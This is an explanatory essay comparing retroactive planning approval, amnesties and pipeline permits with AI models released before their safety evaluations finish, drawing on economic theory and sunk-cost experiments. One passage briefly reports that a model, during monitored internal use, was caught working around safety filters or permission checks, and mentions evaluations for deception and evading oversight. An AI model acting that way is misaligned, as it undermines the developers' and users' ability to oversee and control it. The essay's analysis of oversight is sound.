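# Approval after the fact: what retroactive permits and amnesties show about AI models released before their safety evaluations finish

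## What it means to approve something that already exists

In May 2026 the US Army Corps of Engineers gave the Dakota Access Pipeline final approval to cross under Lake Oahe, a reservoir on the Missouri River, nine years after oil began to flow (Steurer, *Army Corps grants final approval for Dakota Access Pipeline*, 2026). A federal judge had cancelled the first permit in 2020 because the Corps had issued it without a full environmental review, but the pipeline kept running during the six years the review took. The new permit adds safety conditions, and the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe, whose reservation begins less than a mile downstream, sued in October 2026 to overturn the permit (Dura, *Standing Rock Sioux Tribe Files New Lawsuit to Shut Down Dakota Access*, 2026).

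Governments require permission in advance for many activities, such as opening a mine or selling a new medicine. For large projects, the decision normally waits for an environmental impact assessment, a study of the project's likely effects on its surroundings. Sometimes the project goes ahead anyway. The owner may never have applied, or a court may have later found the permit invalid, as happened with the pipeline. The reviewer is then judging something that people have already paid for and may depend on. Similarly, an artificial intelligence company can release a model to the public before anyone has finished testing it for dangers.

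### Prior approval, retrospective approval, amnesty and grandfathering

**Prior approval** is a rule that a project or product may not go ahead until a reviewer approves it. For example, if a family in England wants to add a kitchen to the back of their house, and it is large enough to need planning permission, they send drawings to the local council and wait for it to agree before digging the foundation.

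**Retrospective approval** is permission a reviewer grants to something that already exists or operates without the approval it needed. Here the family builds the kitchen first and applies later. In England, according to Planning Portal's *Retrospective planning permission*, the council can ask the owner to apply for work already done, and it then treats the application in the usual way. If it refuses, it can issue an enforcement notice, a formal order to put things back as they were. Under the government's guidance for England, *Enforcement and post-permission matters* (2014, since revised), the family can either file a late application or argue for permission in an appeal against the enforcement notice, but not both.

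An **amnesty** makes a whole class of past violations lawful, usually for a fee and up to a cut-off date. Suppose Parliament made every unpermitted extension finished before a certain New Year's Day lawful once its owner paid £500. A clerk would only need to check the date and the payment, whereas a council officer handling a retrospective application has to decide whether the particular extension is acceptable.

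England's nearest equivalent to an amnesty is a time limit. If the council takes no action within ten years of the kitchen's substantial completion, it generally loses the power to act. Unlike with an amnesty, the family pays nothing and each building gains protection separately. A family that deliberately hid the kitchen can lose that protection.

**Grandfathering** means exempting what already exists from a new rule, either temporarily or permanently. Suppose the kitchen needed no permission when the family built it, and Parliament tightened the law a year later but exempted finished buildings. The family has broken no rule, so there is nothing to forgive. The time limit just described includes a real example. The limit for building work used to be four years, and when the government raised it to ten, it kept the old limit for work substantially completed before 25 April 2024. A kitchen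 finished without permission in March 2024 would normally be safe from enforcement in March 2028, but if the work had finished in May 2024, the family would have to wait until May 2034.

### What a review can still do once the building stands

Before construction, the council can refuse the kitchen, have the family move it a metre away from the neighbour's fence, or ask for a lower roof. Any of these means new drawings and a delay for the family. Once the kitchen is built, moving it means demolishing it, and lowering the roof means removing the existing one. The council can still attach conditions, such as frosted glass in a side window. Otherwise it can order the owner to remove all or part of the work, and an owner who ignores the order can be fined.

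The formal standard is the same for a late application. Under *Enforcement and post-permission matters*, the council has to consider it in the normal way, and nobody may assume that the council will agree. But while refusing the drawings stops the kitchen from being built, refusing a kitchen that already exists leaves it standing until the council also decides to enforce. Enforcement is discretionary. The council acts when it thinks action "expedient", and where relevant it should take into account the health, housing needs and welfare of the people affected, who now include a family that cooks in the building.

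Councils also weigh the cost of enforcement. Bath & North East Somerset Council tells residents that it aims to assess any harm and decide whether action is in the public interest, not to punish people for breaking planning rules. Because investigations and prosecutions cost a good deal of public money, it pursues them only where it finds the harm unacceptable. The council adds that building without permission is not in itself illegal unless the building is listed. Disobeying an enforcement notice is a crime, however, and a court can impose an unlimited fine. So the family that builds first mainly risks having to undo the work and having trouble selling the house.

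The guidance also allows a partial outcome, which planners call under-enforcement. A council that could have ordered the family to demolish the whole kitchen may require only a lower roof. Once the family complies, the law treats the rest of the kitchen as having planning permission. A reviewer who accepts a partial remedy therefore approves the rest, even if nobody ever judged it acceptable on its merits.

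Two kinds of cost are easy to confuse here. The sunk cost is money or effort already spent that no later decision can recover. The removal cost is what it takes to close, demolish or withdraw what already exists, including losses to those who rely on it. A late review has an advantage over an early one because reviewers can measure effects they would otherwise have had to predict, such as how much light a building has taken from its neighbours.

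### How an AI model reaches the public

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the research written with guidance from over 100 experts, divide the making of such a model into stages, which in practice overlap:

1. Developers collect and clean an enormous body of text, images and other data.
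2. In pre-training they run this data through the model for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The process adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output.
3. In post-training they refine the result with further examples and with feedback on its answers, alternating between adjustments and tests.
4. They combine the model with other software, such as a chat window and filters for harmful content, to make a usable product.
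5. They deploy it, either internally for their own use or externally for customers and the public.
6. They monitor how it performs and update it.

Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading AI system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers spend most of that money before anyone can test the finished model, so the comparison with the kitchen needs care. Prior approval of a building comes before construction starts, but even a pre-release test of an AI model examines something that already exists, though the public does not yet rely on it.

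Even that line is blurred, because a model can be in use well before its general release. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. In June it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to everyone, with new safeguards that divert requests on subjects such as hacking to a weaker model. Staff use a model earlier still. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company monitored internal use of a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and caught it working around safety filters or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. Internal use produces evidence about a model, but it also exposes the company to whatever the model does.

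A **pre-release evaluation** is a test of a model's dangerous abilities and behaviour, run by the developer or an outside tester before the public can use the model. Some evaluations measure whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into a computer network or speed up AI research. Others test the model's safeguards. In red-teaming, for example, testers act as attackers and try to get past the model's refusals. Developers also look at how the model behaves, including whether it deceives its users or evades oversight.

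Developers compare many of the results with thresholds. In September 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. The first finding calls for safeguards, and a model that could replace those experts would call for stronger ones. An evaluation can also be complete for one version of a model and missing for the version that customers get, because developers take snapshots at several points in training and keep some versions without safeguards. Unless it states otherwise, Anthropic reports results for the final snapshots.

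A **system card** is the document in which a developer reports a model's evaluations and safeguards. Google calls it a model card. The one for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long and includes material that has little to do with danger, such as coding scores. Anthropic ran most of the tests in it, and outside evaluators contributed to the assessment of the most serious risks and to the launch decision. The developer writes the system card itself and no authority has to accept it, although it can look like the file behind a planning permission.

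Whether a model can be recalled depends on how its developer releases it. A **hosted model** runs only on the servers of its developer or a partner, so they can cut off access. An **open-weight model** is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download. Bengio and colleagues set out seven levels of openness, from models that no outsider can access to models published with all their data and code. Recall becomes impossible at the level where the weights can be downloaded. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can still delete its own copy, which deters casual users, but copies on private machines remain, and the developer cannot make anyone install a fix.

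A company can quickly shut off access to a hosted model. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, under export control law, to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that the company was cutting off every customer. It restored access on 1 July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Anthropic protested that the flaw at issue was minor. It also argued that the flaw did not justify recalling a commercial product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", an argument a company could not make about a model it had not yet released.

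### Whose approval, and what the evidence can settle

In most cases an AI developer needs no official permission to release a model. In the United States, the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2 June 2026) directed agencies to design a voluntary scheme under which developers may give the government access to models with advanced hacking abilities for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order expressly says it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models. A few jurisdictions have begun to turn some safety practices into legal duties, but Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for checking, before release, a developer's own decision that a risk is acceptable.

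"Approval" of an AI model therefore often means that the company has signed it off under its own policy. Twelve companies had published such policies by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. Nine of the twelve included conditions for halting a planned release. It is as if the family with the kitchen had written the planning rules and were also the planning committee. A company can still decide against a release, as Anthropic did when it chose not to make Mythos Preview generally available because the model's abilities had grown so much. It made that decision before the public had the model.

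Strictly speaking, approval can be retrospective only where the law required approval. The closest case in AI is a model released before its developer or an outside tester has finished evaluating it, so that the remaining tests are done on a model that already has paying users. One question is whether the pressures on a council officer assessing a finished kitchen, or on an agency assessing a working pipeline, also affect those tests. Another is which institutions have refused or removed something despite those pressures.

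The refusal rate for late applications doesn't show whether reviewers are reluctant to refuse work that already exists. English councils can invite a late application when they already see a reasonable prospect of approving the work, and they can decline to consider one after issuing an enforcement notice. The applications that reach a decision are probably the better ones, so a high approval rate might only mean that most of the buildings were fine. Reluctance to refuse can also be justified. If demolishing a finished kitchen would do more harm than leaving it, the council is right to leave it, even if it would also have been right to refuse the plans a year earlier.

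Theory helps distinguish a sound change of mind from an error. Experiments can test for the error directly by giving two groups the same decision and varying only the money already spent, though participants seldom have much to lose. Court records from India and the United States cover decisions with real stakes and include judges' stated reasons, but only for disputes that somebody thought worth bringing. Amnesties for illegal building and land clearing may also affect what other people do, because those who expect forgiveness may stop asking for permission. Statistical studies can check whether this happens.

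Medicines are the closest parallel in form to AI models, because regulators have allowed some onto the market before their trials finished and then had to decide whether to take them away from patients. Case histories of projects that owners had to stop or demolish cannot establish how often regulators refuse approval, but they are useful for studying what a refusal needs in order to succeed. The record on AI is short, and developers wrote much of it. For a handful of cases so far, it can show whether a model was released before its tests were finished and what happened when someone tried to withdraw it.

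## Why a later review reaches a different answer, in theory

Suppose a company wants to build a factory beside a river. The factory would cost £100 million to build and would produce £120 million in benefits for the company and the public combined. Closing and demolishing it later would cost another £30 million. A reviewer must compare these figures with the expected harm from pollution, which is calculated by multiplying each possible harm by its probability and adding the results. The reviewer makes no mistakes and gives everyone's gains and losses equal weight. For simplicity, assume that all the benefit and harm come after the review, and that demolition prevents both.

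### Two thresholds for one factory

Before construction, refusing the factory leaves everyone where they were, so refusal is worth zero. Approval is worth £20 million (120 − 100) minus the expected harm, so the reviewer should refuse if that harm is more than £20 million.

Now suppose the company has built the factory without waiting for an answer. The £100 million is gone whatever the reviewer decides. Keeping the factory is worth £120 million minus the harm, and demolishing it is worth −£30 million, so demolition is better only if the harm exceeds £150 million.

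The totals below, in millions of pounds, run from the start of the project and include the building cost.

| Expected harm | Never build | Build and keep | Build and demolish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | −130 |
| 80 | 0 | −60 | −130 |
| 200 | 0 | −180 | −130 |

If the factory does £80 million of harm, not building it would have been best, but that is no longer an option once it stands. Keeping it loses £60 million, and demolishing it loses £130 million. A reviewer who would have refused the plans is therefore right to let the factory stay, though society is £60 million worse off than if the company had asked first.

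The gap between the thresholds is £130 million, the building cost plus the removal cost. It grows as construction proceeds. Suppose an inspector finds the site when the company has spent £10 million and clearing it would cost £3 million. Finishing the factory would then bring £120 million for a further £90 million, a gain of £30 million minus the harm, while stopping would lose £3 million. The inspector should therefore stop the work if the harm exceeds £33 million.

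Even with a higher threshold, a late reviewer may refuse approval, because the reviewer may know more by then. A reviewer should permit a factory with an expected harm of 10, but should order it demolished if it turns out to cause a harm of 200.

### Rational leniency and the sunk-cost error

The late reviewer in this example ignores the £100 million. A reviewer who commits the sunk-cost error counts it as money that demolition would waste, so demolition seems to cost £130 million instead of £30 million, and the threshold rises from £150 million to £250 million. If the harm is £200 million, this reviewer keeps a factory that will lose society £80 million from now on, when removing it would lose only £30 million.

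Leniency alone therefore doesn't prove that a late reviewer has made the sunk-cost error. Suppose two factories have the same future benefits, harm and removal cost, but one cost £100 million to build and the other £40 million. A rational late reviewer would apply the £150 million threshold to both, while a reviewer making the sunk-cost error would apply a threshold of £250 million to the first and £190 million to the second. Such pairs are hard to find outside the laboratory, because expensive projects usually also bring larger benefits and cost more to remove.

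Companies' decisions about their own money raise the same difficulty. In *Investment and Hysteresis*, Dixit (1992) observed that firms stay in business for long periods while making operating losses. He argued that the theory of options can explain this without assuming that the firms are throwing good money after bad. A firm that closes a plant gives up the chance to profit from it if prices recover, and reopening is expensive, so keeping it open at a loss for a while can be sensible.

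The £150 million threshold also depends on whose losses the reviewer counts. Suppose £70 million of the benefit goes to the company and the other £50 million to the public, and that the company would bear £20 million of the removal cost and workers and customers the other £10 million. A reviewer who considers only the public would refuse the plans if the harm exceeded £50 million, and order demolition if it exceeded £60 million. The gap between the two thresholds shrinks from £30 million to £10 million because the company's share of the removal cost is left out. A reviewer might exclude the company's losses because it chose to take the risk, although demolition would still destroy something useful, whoever paid for it. Agencies differ on this. Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026), in *Regulation and responsible innovation*, note that many have a mandate to protect consumers rather than to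 maximise the total gain to everyone.

The time a project has left also matters. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, model a regulator who learns a project's true effect only after it starts. Undoing the project costs k, and the period still to come counts n times as much as the trial period. The regulator should undo it only if the loss per period is greater than k/n. If removing a factory costs £30 million and it has ten years left, removal is worthwhile only if the factory causes society a net loss of more than £3 million a year. With two years left, the threshold rises to £15 million a year. So the longer a review takes while the factory runs, the harder removal is to justify, even if the factory is no less harmful than before.

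### What a test is worth before construction

Demolition cannot reverse every harm. Suppose the same factory is harmless except for a 5% chance that its waste will leak and permanently ruin the underground water supply, a harm of £200 million. A site survey would show whether the waste will leak.

Building now is worth 20 − (0.05 × 200) = 10. If the reviewer has to choose between building now and never building, building now is the better choice. But the company could survey the site first. There is a 95% chance that the ground is sound and the factory goes ahead, which gains 20, and a 5% chance that the reviewer refuses it, which gains nothing. Surveying first is therefore worth 0.95 × 20 = 19, before subtracting the cost of the survey and the delay. As long as these together cost less than £9 million, the survey should come first.

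Economists call this £9 million the option value, or quasi-option value, of waiting. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced the idea in 1974, in a paper about whether to develop natural land. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates their model simply. An owner can develop a tract of land now or later, and cannot undo the development. The future benefits are uncertain now but become clear before the later decision. For two possible actions, A and B, the option value is

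E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B])

where E means the average over everything that might turn out to be true. On the left of the minus sign, the owner learns the truth and then picks the better action. On the right, the owner has to pick the action that is better on average and live with it. The difference is never negative, because an owner who has learned the truth can still make the choice they would have made without it. For the factory it is 19 − 10 = 9. Fisher also shows that the same formula gives the value to a firm of being able to postpone an investment. It does not require anyone to dislike risk.

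Claude Henry published a related result in the same year. As summarised in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996), it says that a rational person who expects to know more before making later choices will take a less irreversible position today. The result is firmest for all-or-nothing choices like the factory. When the owner can choose how much to build, it can fail under some assumptions about how willing people are to shift spending between periods. However, *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* found that it holds more widely than economists had generally recognised.

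Building now can be the better choice even when a project is irreversible. If the delay cost £12 million, testing first would be worth £7 million and building now would still be worth £10 million. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, defended the original paper on this point, quoting its statement that an action's irreversibility "does not mean that it should not be undertaken".

A delay is also worth only as much as the information it brings. The OECD chapter *Quasi-option value* points out that waiting gains nothing if nobody can resolve the uncertainty. A poor test is worth correspondingly less. If the survey detected only half of the leaky sites, testing first would be worth 14.5 before the cost of delay, and the option value would fall from 9 to 4.5.

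There is little evidence on how large option values are in practice. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified conserving more forest, but mattered much less than conventional questions, such as how to value the forest's benefits to the rest of the world. By contrast, in a small survey about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, the 158 respondents valued being able to wait a year and learn more at over 75% of what they would pay, on average, for cleaner water.

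In the factory example, building first eliminates the option value. If the waste ruins the water supply before the survey is finished, the reviewer learns of the damage too late to prevent it.

### Developers who expect forgiveness

Whether a company builds early depends on what it expects the authorities to do afterwards. Suppose starting early earns the company an extra £15 million, because it can sell its products sooner. It will pay a fine of £5 million for building without permission. If the authorities make it remove the factory, it loses £130 million, the building cost plus the removal cost. With a probability q of removal, starting early is worth

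15 − 5 − 130q

At a 5% chance of removal, the company gains £3.5 million on average by starting early, but at a 10% chance it loses £3 million. It breaks even at a chance of 10/130, or about 7.7%.

The authorities would therefore like to announce that they will demolish every unapproved factory whose harm exceeds £20 million, the threshold they apply to plans. If companies believed this, they would wait for approval and no factory would have to be demolished. But if a company builds anyway and the harm is £80 million, demolishing the factory would leave society £70 million worse off than keeping it. Companies can do this calculation too, so those that do have no reason to believe the threat.

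This problem is called time inconsistency, which means that the best plan to announce today is not the best one to carry out tomorrow. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates it with houses on a flood plain. Society would be better off if nobody built there, but once people have, it is worth paying for dams and levees to protect them. People expect this protection, so they build the houses, and the government then builds the dams. If they knew the government would not protect them, they would live elsewhere.

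Kydland and Prescott write that the failure is "not due to myopia", because at each stage the government considers the whole future and chooses what is best from then on. However, nothing makes the later government consider how its leniency, once people foresee it, affects what they build beforehand. Patents pose the same problem. Once someone has invented a product, society would gain by letting everyone copy it. Few people would propose this as a policy, since it would obviously discourage future inventors, and governments set the length of patents by a general rule instead.

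A rule can help with factories too. If the fine were £15 million, starting early would be unprofitable even if the company were sure of keeping the factory. A fine is a more believable threat than demolition because collecting it transfers money without destroying anything useful. But it has to match what the company gains by starting early, and Figueroa and colleagues point out that the law often limits the size of fines. An amnesty encourages early starts if people expect another one, because they then assume a lower chance of removal.

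Companies can also make removal more expensive. If the company designed its factory so that removal cost £60 million instead of £30 million, the late threshold would rise from £150 million to £180 million. Ottaviani and Wickelgren suggest Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp as an example. US and European regulators approved it in 2014, and six years later the US Federal Trade Commission sued over it. By then Facebook had begun to integrate the two services, which would make a break-up more expensive. A company that does this loses more if the regulator orders removal anyway. Even so, in Ottaviani and Wickelgren's model, a company that can choose the cost of reversal sets it higher than is best for society.

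The prospect of a late review also affects whether a company looks for harm. In the model by Figueroa and colleagues, a company divides its resources between developing a product and investigating its dangers, and the regulator can investigate only once the product is on sale. They find that if the regulator then acts efficiently, the company has no reason to investigate early. If the expected harm is modest, the regulator allows a product whose harm is unknown, so finding the harm can only bring a fine. If the expected harm is large, the regulator bans such a product. The company could avoid the ban by establishing the size of the harm, but the fine would then take all its profit.

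To get companies to investigate, the regulator has to depart from what would be efficient at that stage, for example by banning some products without proof of harm even when the expected harm is small. The result applies mainly to products that companies cannot easily modify once they know the harm. A developer that can retrain a model or add a filter has more reason to look for problems early.

### Collingridge's dilemma

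David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a wider version of the problem, now known as Collingridge's dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but people cannot foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are clear, the technology has become part of the economy and of people's lives, and changing it is slow and expensive.

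In the factory example, the late reviewer can measure the harm that the early reviewer has to guess, but has to apply a threshold of £150 million instead of £20 million. A more careful early review helps only as far as the harm is predictable, and a stricter late review does not recover the building cost.

Another way to ease the dilemma is to keep the technology cheap to change. Ottaviani and Wickelgren show how much difference this makes. Suppose a new product will be on sale for a trial year and then, if the regulator allows it, for four more. It is equally likely to bring society £10 million a year or to cost it £20 million a year, and only the trial year will show which. On average it would cost society £5 million a year, so a regulator who could decide only once should refuse it.

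If the regulator can withdraw the product after the trial, the trial year still loses £5 million on average. Half the time the product turns out well and brings £40 million over the next four years, which adds £20 million to the average. The other half of the time, the regulator withdraws the product and pays the withdrawal cost. Allowing the trial is therefore worth £15 million minus half the withdrawal cost. If withdrawal is free, that is a gain of £15 million. If it costs £40 million, the trial loses £5 million on average, even though the regulator would still be right to withdraw a bad product afterwards. The regulator should allow the trial only if withdrawal costs less than £30 million.

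### When reviewing later is the better choice

The case for late review is that some harms show up only in use, and that waiting for tests deprives people of something useful. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made this case for AI in an interview quoted in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026). He said that AI's risks are real but that the only way to address them properly is to "ship product and learn".

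Fisher and Hanemann accept part of this argument. They write that the case for building part of a project is stronger when that is the only way to learn about the project's effects. For example, a company may have to drill exploratory wells off the California coast to find out whether there is enough oil to sell. But they think building is rarely the only way to learn about environmental damage. Biologists can study the medicinal value of a forest's plants without anyone clearing the forest. Even when building is the only way to learn, a small amount may be enough.

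Suppose the factory's waste would take years to reach the water supply, and monitoring wells around the site would reveal a leak in time to close the factory. Building at once is then worth (0.95 × £20 million) − (0.05 × £130 million) = £12.5 million, while surveying first is still worth £19 million minus the cost of delay. So building at once is better if the delay costs more than £6.5 million. If the survey could find only half of the leaky sites and the wells would catch the rest, that threshold falls to £3.25 million. But if the leak would ruin the water before anyone noticed, the threshold goes back up to £9 million.

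So in this theoretical model, late review is better when delay causes large losses, use reveals what tests miss, and someone can still easily prevent most of the harm after finding it. A hosted AI model meets the last condition better than an open-weight model, although cutting off access does not undo what users have already done with it.

Economists who study AI disagree about when to release it partly because they make different assumptions about how people learn. Guerreiro and colleagues compare two papers from 2024. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman assumed that society learns about the risk of disaster as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology, and found reasons to delay it. Joshua Gans assumed that society learns by adopting the technology, and found that this can justify releasing it faster if adoption can be reversed.

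Guerreiro and colleagues recommend two stages. A regulator first decides whether a developer may release a model to everyone or must first try it on a limited group of users. After a trial, the regulator uses the results to decide whether to approve a general release or withdraw the model. They cite Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview as an example of such a trial, although the company, not a regulator, chose the restriction. In their model, the chance of learning something rises with the number of users, but each additional user adds less than the one before. If a small group reveals most of what there is to know, there is little reason to expose everyone else at the same time.

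They leave the decision to a regulator because they assume that developers are more optimistic about the risks than the rest of society. A small disagreement about the risks can change the decision. Suppose testing would delay the factory at a cost of £5 million. The reviewer, who puts the chance of disaster at 5%, values testing first at £14 million and building now at £10 million, and so would test first. A company that puts the chance at 1% values testing first at £14.8 million and building now at £18 million, and so would build now. Both calculations are correct, and this company would still build now even if it had to pay for the whole disaster itself.

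The possibility of withdrawal can also improve how companies behave during a trial. Ottaviani and Wickelgren find that a company may give up some profit to persuade the regulator to let its product continue. They suggest that Facebook may have had this in mind when it limited mass forwarding on WhatsApp to reduce misinformation. But a company that fears having to undo a good project may never start it. The regulator can avoid this by offering compensation for removal or by promising not to reopen the decision, but if it makes that promise, it gives up the chance to correct a mistake.

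Loseto, Henry and Ottaviani (2022), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, compare prior authorisation with later withdrawal and with liability, under which companies pay for the harm they cause. They conclude that when regulators require prior authorisation, they should grant it leniently. That advice fits products that a regulator can still withdraw after bad news. A trial on a small group helps keep withdrawal possible, because fewer people depend on the product when the regulator has to decide.

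## Experiments on sunk costs and on ways to reduce their pull

Two factories that differ only in what they cost to build are hard to find, but experimenters can invent them. Since the 1970s, psychologists have given groups of people the same decision about a struggling project while varying who started it or how much money has already gone into it. They are looking for **escalation of commitment**, or putting more into a failing course of action because of what one has already put in. Sunk costs are one possible cause. Another is the wish to justify an earlier decision, which the most influential experiment studied.

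### Responsibility for the first decision

In 1976 Barry Staw asked 240 undergraduates at the University of Illinois to act as a company's financial officer. Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025) describe and repeat the experiment in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment and Regret Aversion*. The company first gave $10 million to one of its two divisions. Some students chose the division themselves, while others learned that another officer had chosen it. All the students then saw five years of results, in which the chosen division had either recovered or declined further while the other had done the opposite. Finally, they divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

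Students gave more to the original division if they had chosen it themselves, and they gave the most when their own choice had failed. The effect of being responsible for the choice was 0.49, measured by Cohen's d, which is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. At d = 0.5, the average member of the higher-scoring group scores higher than about 69% of the other group.

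Dhanda and colleagues registered their plan, then repeated the experiment with 400 people recruited online. The table gives the average amount, in millions of dollars, that went to the division chosen first.

| Results after five years | Participant chose the division | Someone else chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Division did well | 11.49 | 9.02 |
| Division did badly | 8.41 | 6.99 |

Responsibility still mattered (d = 0.41), but the rest of Staw's result did not replicate. His students had given more to failing divisions than to successful ones, and these participants did the reverse. Even those who had picked the failing division gave it less than half of the new money. Participants also favoured their own choice at least as much when it had done well, which is odd if the motive is to justify a failure. A simpler explanation is that people who pick a division already think it has better prospects,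 and keep some of that opinion when the results disappoint.

Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, found no effect of responsibility among 365 Polish speakers. Their sample gave them an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.26. They left out one step, in which Staw had asked the students who made the first choice to justify it briefly in writing. Giving reasons may itself make people more committed to a decision. If so, the omission matters when applying the result to officials, who often have to give reasons. The two replications also differed in language and recruitment, so it is unclear which of these differences explains their different results. Earlier attempts had mixed results too. According to Białek and colleagues, one experiment found escalation in simulated management decisions, another found none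 in marketing, and a third found it among German participants but not Chinese ones.

### Money already spent

Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, tested the effect of past spending more directly. They arranged for a university theatre to sell season tickets to the first 60 buyers at the normal $15, at $2 off or at $7 off, in random order. After excluding six people who had bought as couples, they counted how many tickets each of the other 54 used.

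Over the first five plays, full-price buyers used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 for those with the small discount and 3.29 for those with the large one. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly. The experiment measured real behaviour with real money, but the evidence is thin. The early differences only just passed a lenient statistical test, and the price paid had no significant effect over the whole season. The buyers who saved $7 also went about as often as those who saved $2, although they would have wasted much less money by staying home.

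The differences were larger in hypothetical scenarios. Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine running an airline company that had spent $10 million on a plane invisible to radar. With the project 90% complete, a rival starts selling a faster and cheaper one. Of 48 students, 41 would spend the last 10% of the budget to finish. When the company had not started such a project and an employee suggested spending its last $1 million on one, only 10 of 60 agreed. In a follow-up version that asked for a forecast, students who imagined having already invested put the plane's chance of financial success at 41%, against 34% for those who did not. A reviewer who relies on the builder's forecasts could therefore receive a biased figure even if the reviewer makes no sunk-cost error.

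In *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014) combined 100 results from research published between 1976 and 2013 and found an average effect of d = 0.50. The effect was 0.44 (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.62) for decisions about putting more money into a project, which are closer to the cases here than decisions about theatre visits are. Results varied much more than chance would explain. The effect weakened with time for tickets and holidays already paid for, but for continuing projects it was larger when a long time separated the decisions. A reviewer who arrives years after construction therefore can't assume that the effect has weakened.

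Most of these experiments predate preregistration, so unpublished null results could have inflated the average effect. Roth and colleagues calculated that about 148 missing results of zero would be needed to bring the average down to 0.2. Unpublished results are therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, but the calculation doesn't correct for exaggeration in the published ones. Jackson and colleagues (2018) report that a larger review by Dustin Sleesman and colleagues, covering more than 160 studies, also found strong evidence that past spending of time and money is associated with more escalation.

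Why people do this is less certain. Arkes and Blumer argue that people continue because stopping would mean admitting that the money was wasted. Arkes tested this aversion to waste further in 1996. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste*, a replication whose design reviewers assessed before its results were known, reproduced the results of two of the three experiments it repeated.

### When carrying on may be sensible

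People outside the laboratory can have good reasons to persist. Closing may be expensive, as in Dixit's account of firms that operate at a loss. An earlier decision may reflect information that a newcomer lacks, and a manager who keeps abandoning projects may be unable to find people for the next one. An experiment shows that persisting is an error only if it rules out such reasons.

The radar plane experiment does not quite do so. Students who had spent nothing might have assumed that a $1 million plane would be inferior to a $10 million one, so Arkes and Blumer raised the new plane's budget to $10 million. Again, only 10 of 60 students agreed. But those students had to pay $10 million for a plane that the first group could complete for $1 million. Finishing something nearly done is often a better bargain than starting it, as with the half-built factory in the earlier example, and neither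 version removes this difference completely. Roth and colleagues note that researchers have often confused the effect of money spent with that of being close to completion.

Another of Arkes and Blumer's questions avoids the problem. Students imagined that they had bought a $100 ski trip to Michigan and a $50 trip to Wisconsin, then discovered that both were on the same weekend. They could not return or sell either ticket, had nothing left to pay or finish, and expected to enjoy Wisconsin more. Even so, 33 of 61 chose Michigan, which past spending could explain. But 44 of 86 other students also chose Michigan when told that a radio station was offering them either trip for free. Some people may take a higher price as a sign of a better trip, even when told they would enjoy the cheaper one more.

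Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020), in *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, ruled out more of the sensible reasons for sticking with an earlier choice. Participants worked to earn a lottery and could then swap it for one that was plainly better. Keeping the worse lottery could not pay off as an investment or avoid a closing cost, yet 23% kept it. The endowment effect, the tendency to value a thing more because one owns it, accounted for only about a third of this. So some people do make the sunk cost error, though most in this experiment did not.

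Other tests with real stakes have found no sunk-cost effect, or a reverse one. Roth and colleagues describe a computer treasure hunt in which most players ignored what they had paid to reach an island when deciding whether to keep digging there. They also describe a large field experiment in Zambia, where households that paid more for a water purifier did not use it more. Białek and colleagues cite an experiment in which the same participants showed the sunk-cost effect in hypothetical scenarios and a reverse effect when they had to act. Hypothetical answers are therefore a poor guide to the size of the effect when the money is real.

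Reputation is harder to exclude because protecting it can make sense for the individual even when it harms everybody else. For example, an official who keeps a bad project alive to avoid embarrassment may be acting rationally for the sake of their own career. In two preregistered experiments, *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects* found that people persisted more after investing effort, and also when they believed that a partner could see their decision. The effort finding needs some caution because Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) report that a series of attempts to replicate an earlier result on mental effort failed.

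### What has reduced escalation

Knowing the theory of sunk costs does not seem to help much. Arkes and Blumer gave the ski-trip question to economics students whose textbook and lectures had covered sunk costs that semester, and about a third chose the more expensive trip. About the same proportion of psychology students did so, whether or not they had studied economics. Roth and colleagues likewise found no significant benefit from familiarity with economic decisions, although in one experiment in their review, accountants and business students handled a property investment better than psychology students did.

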